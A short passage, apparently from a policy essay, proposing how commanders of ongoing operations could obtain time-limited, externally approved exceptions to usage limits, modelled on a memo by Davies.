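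The commander of an operation already under way could request an exception. Davies's memo is a model for this, because it allowed exemptions only for critical work with no alternative and required a plan to reduce the risk. Only she could approve them. An exception to a usage limit should need approval from an official outside the office that committed the breach, and the committees should receive a copy.

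If lives are at risk and there is no time to ask, the commander should be able to continue and explain within a day. The exception should end with the operation, or after 14 days unless the official signs a new one.
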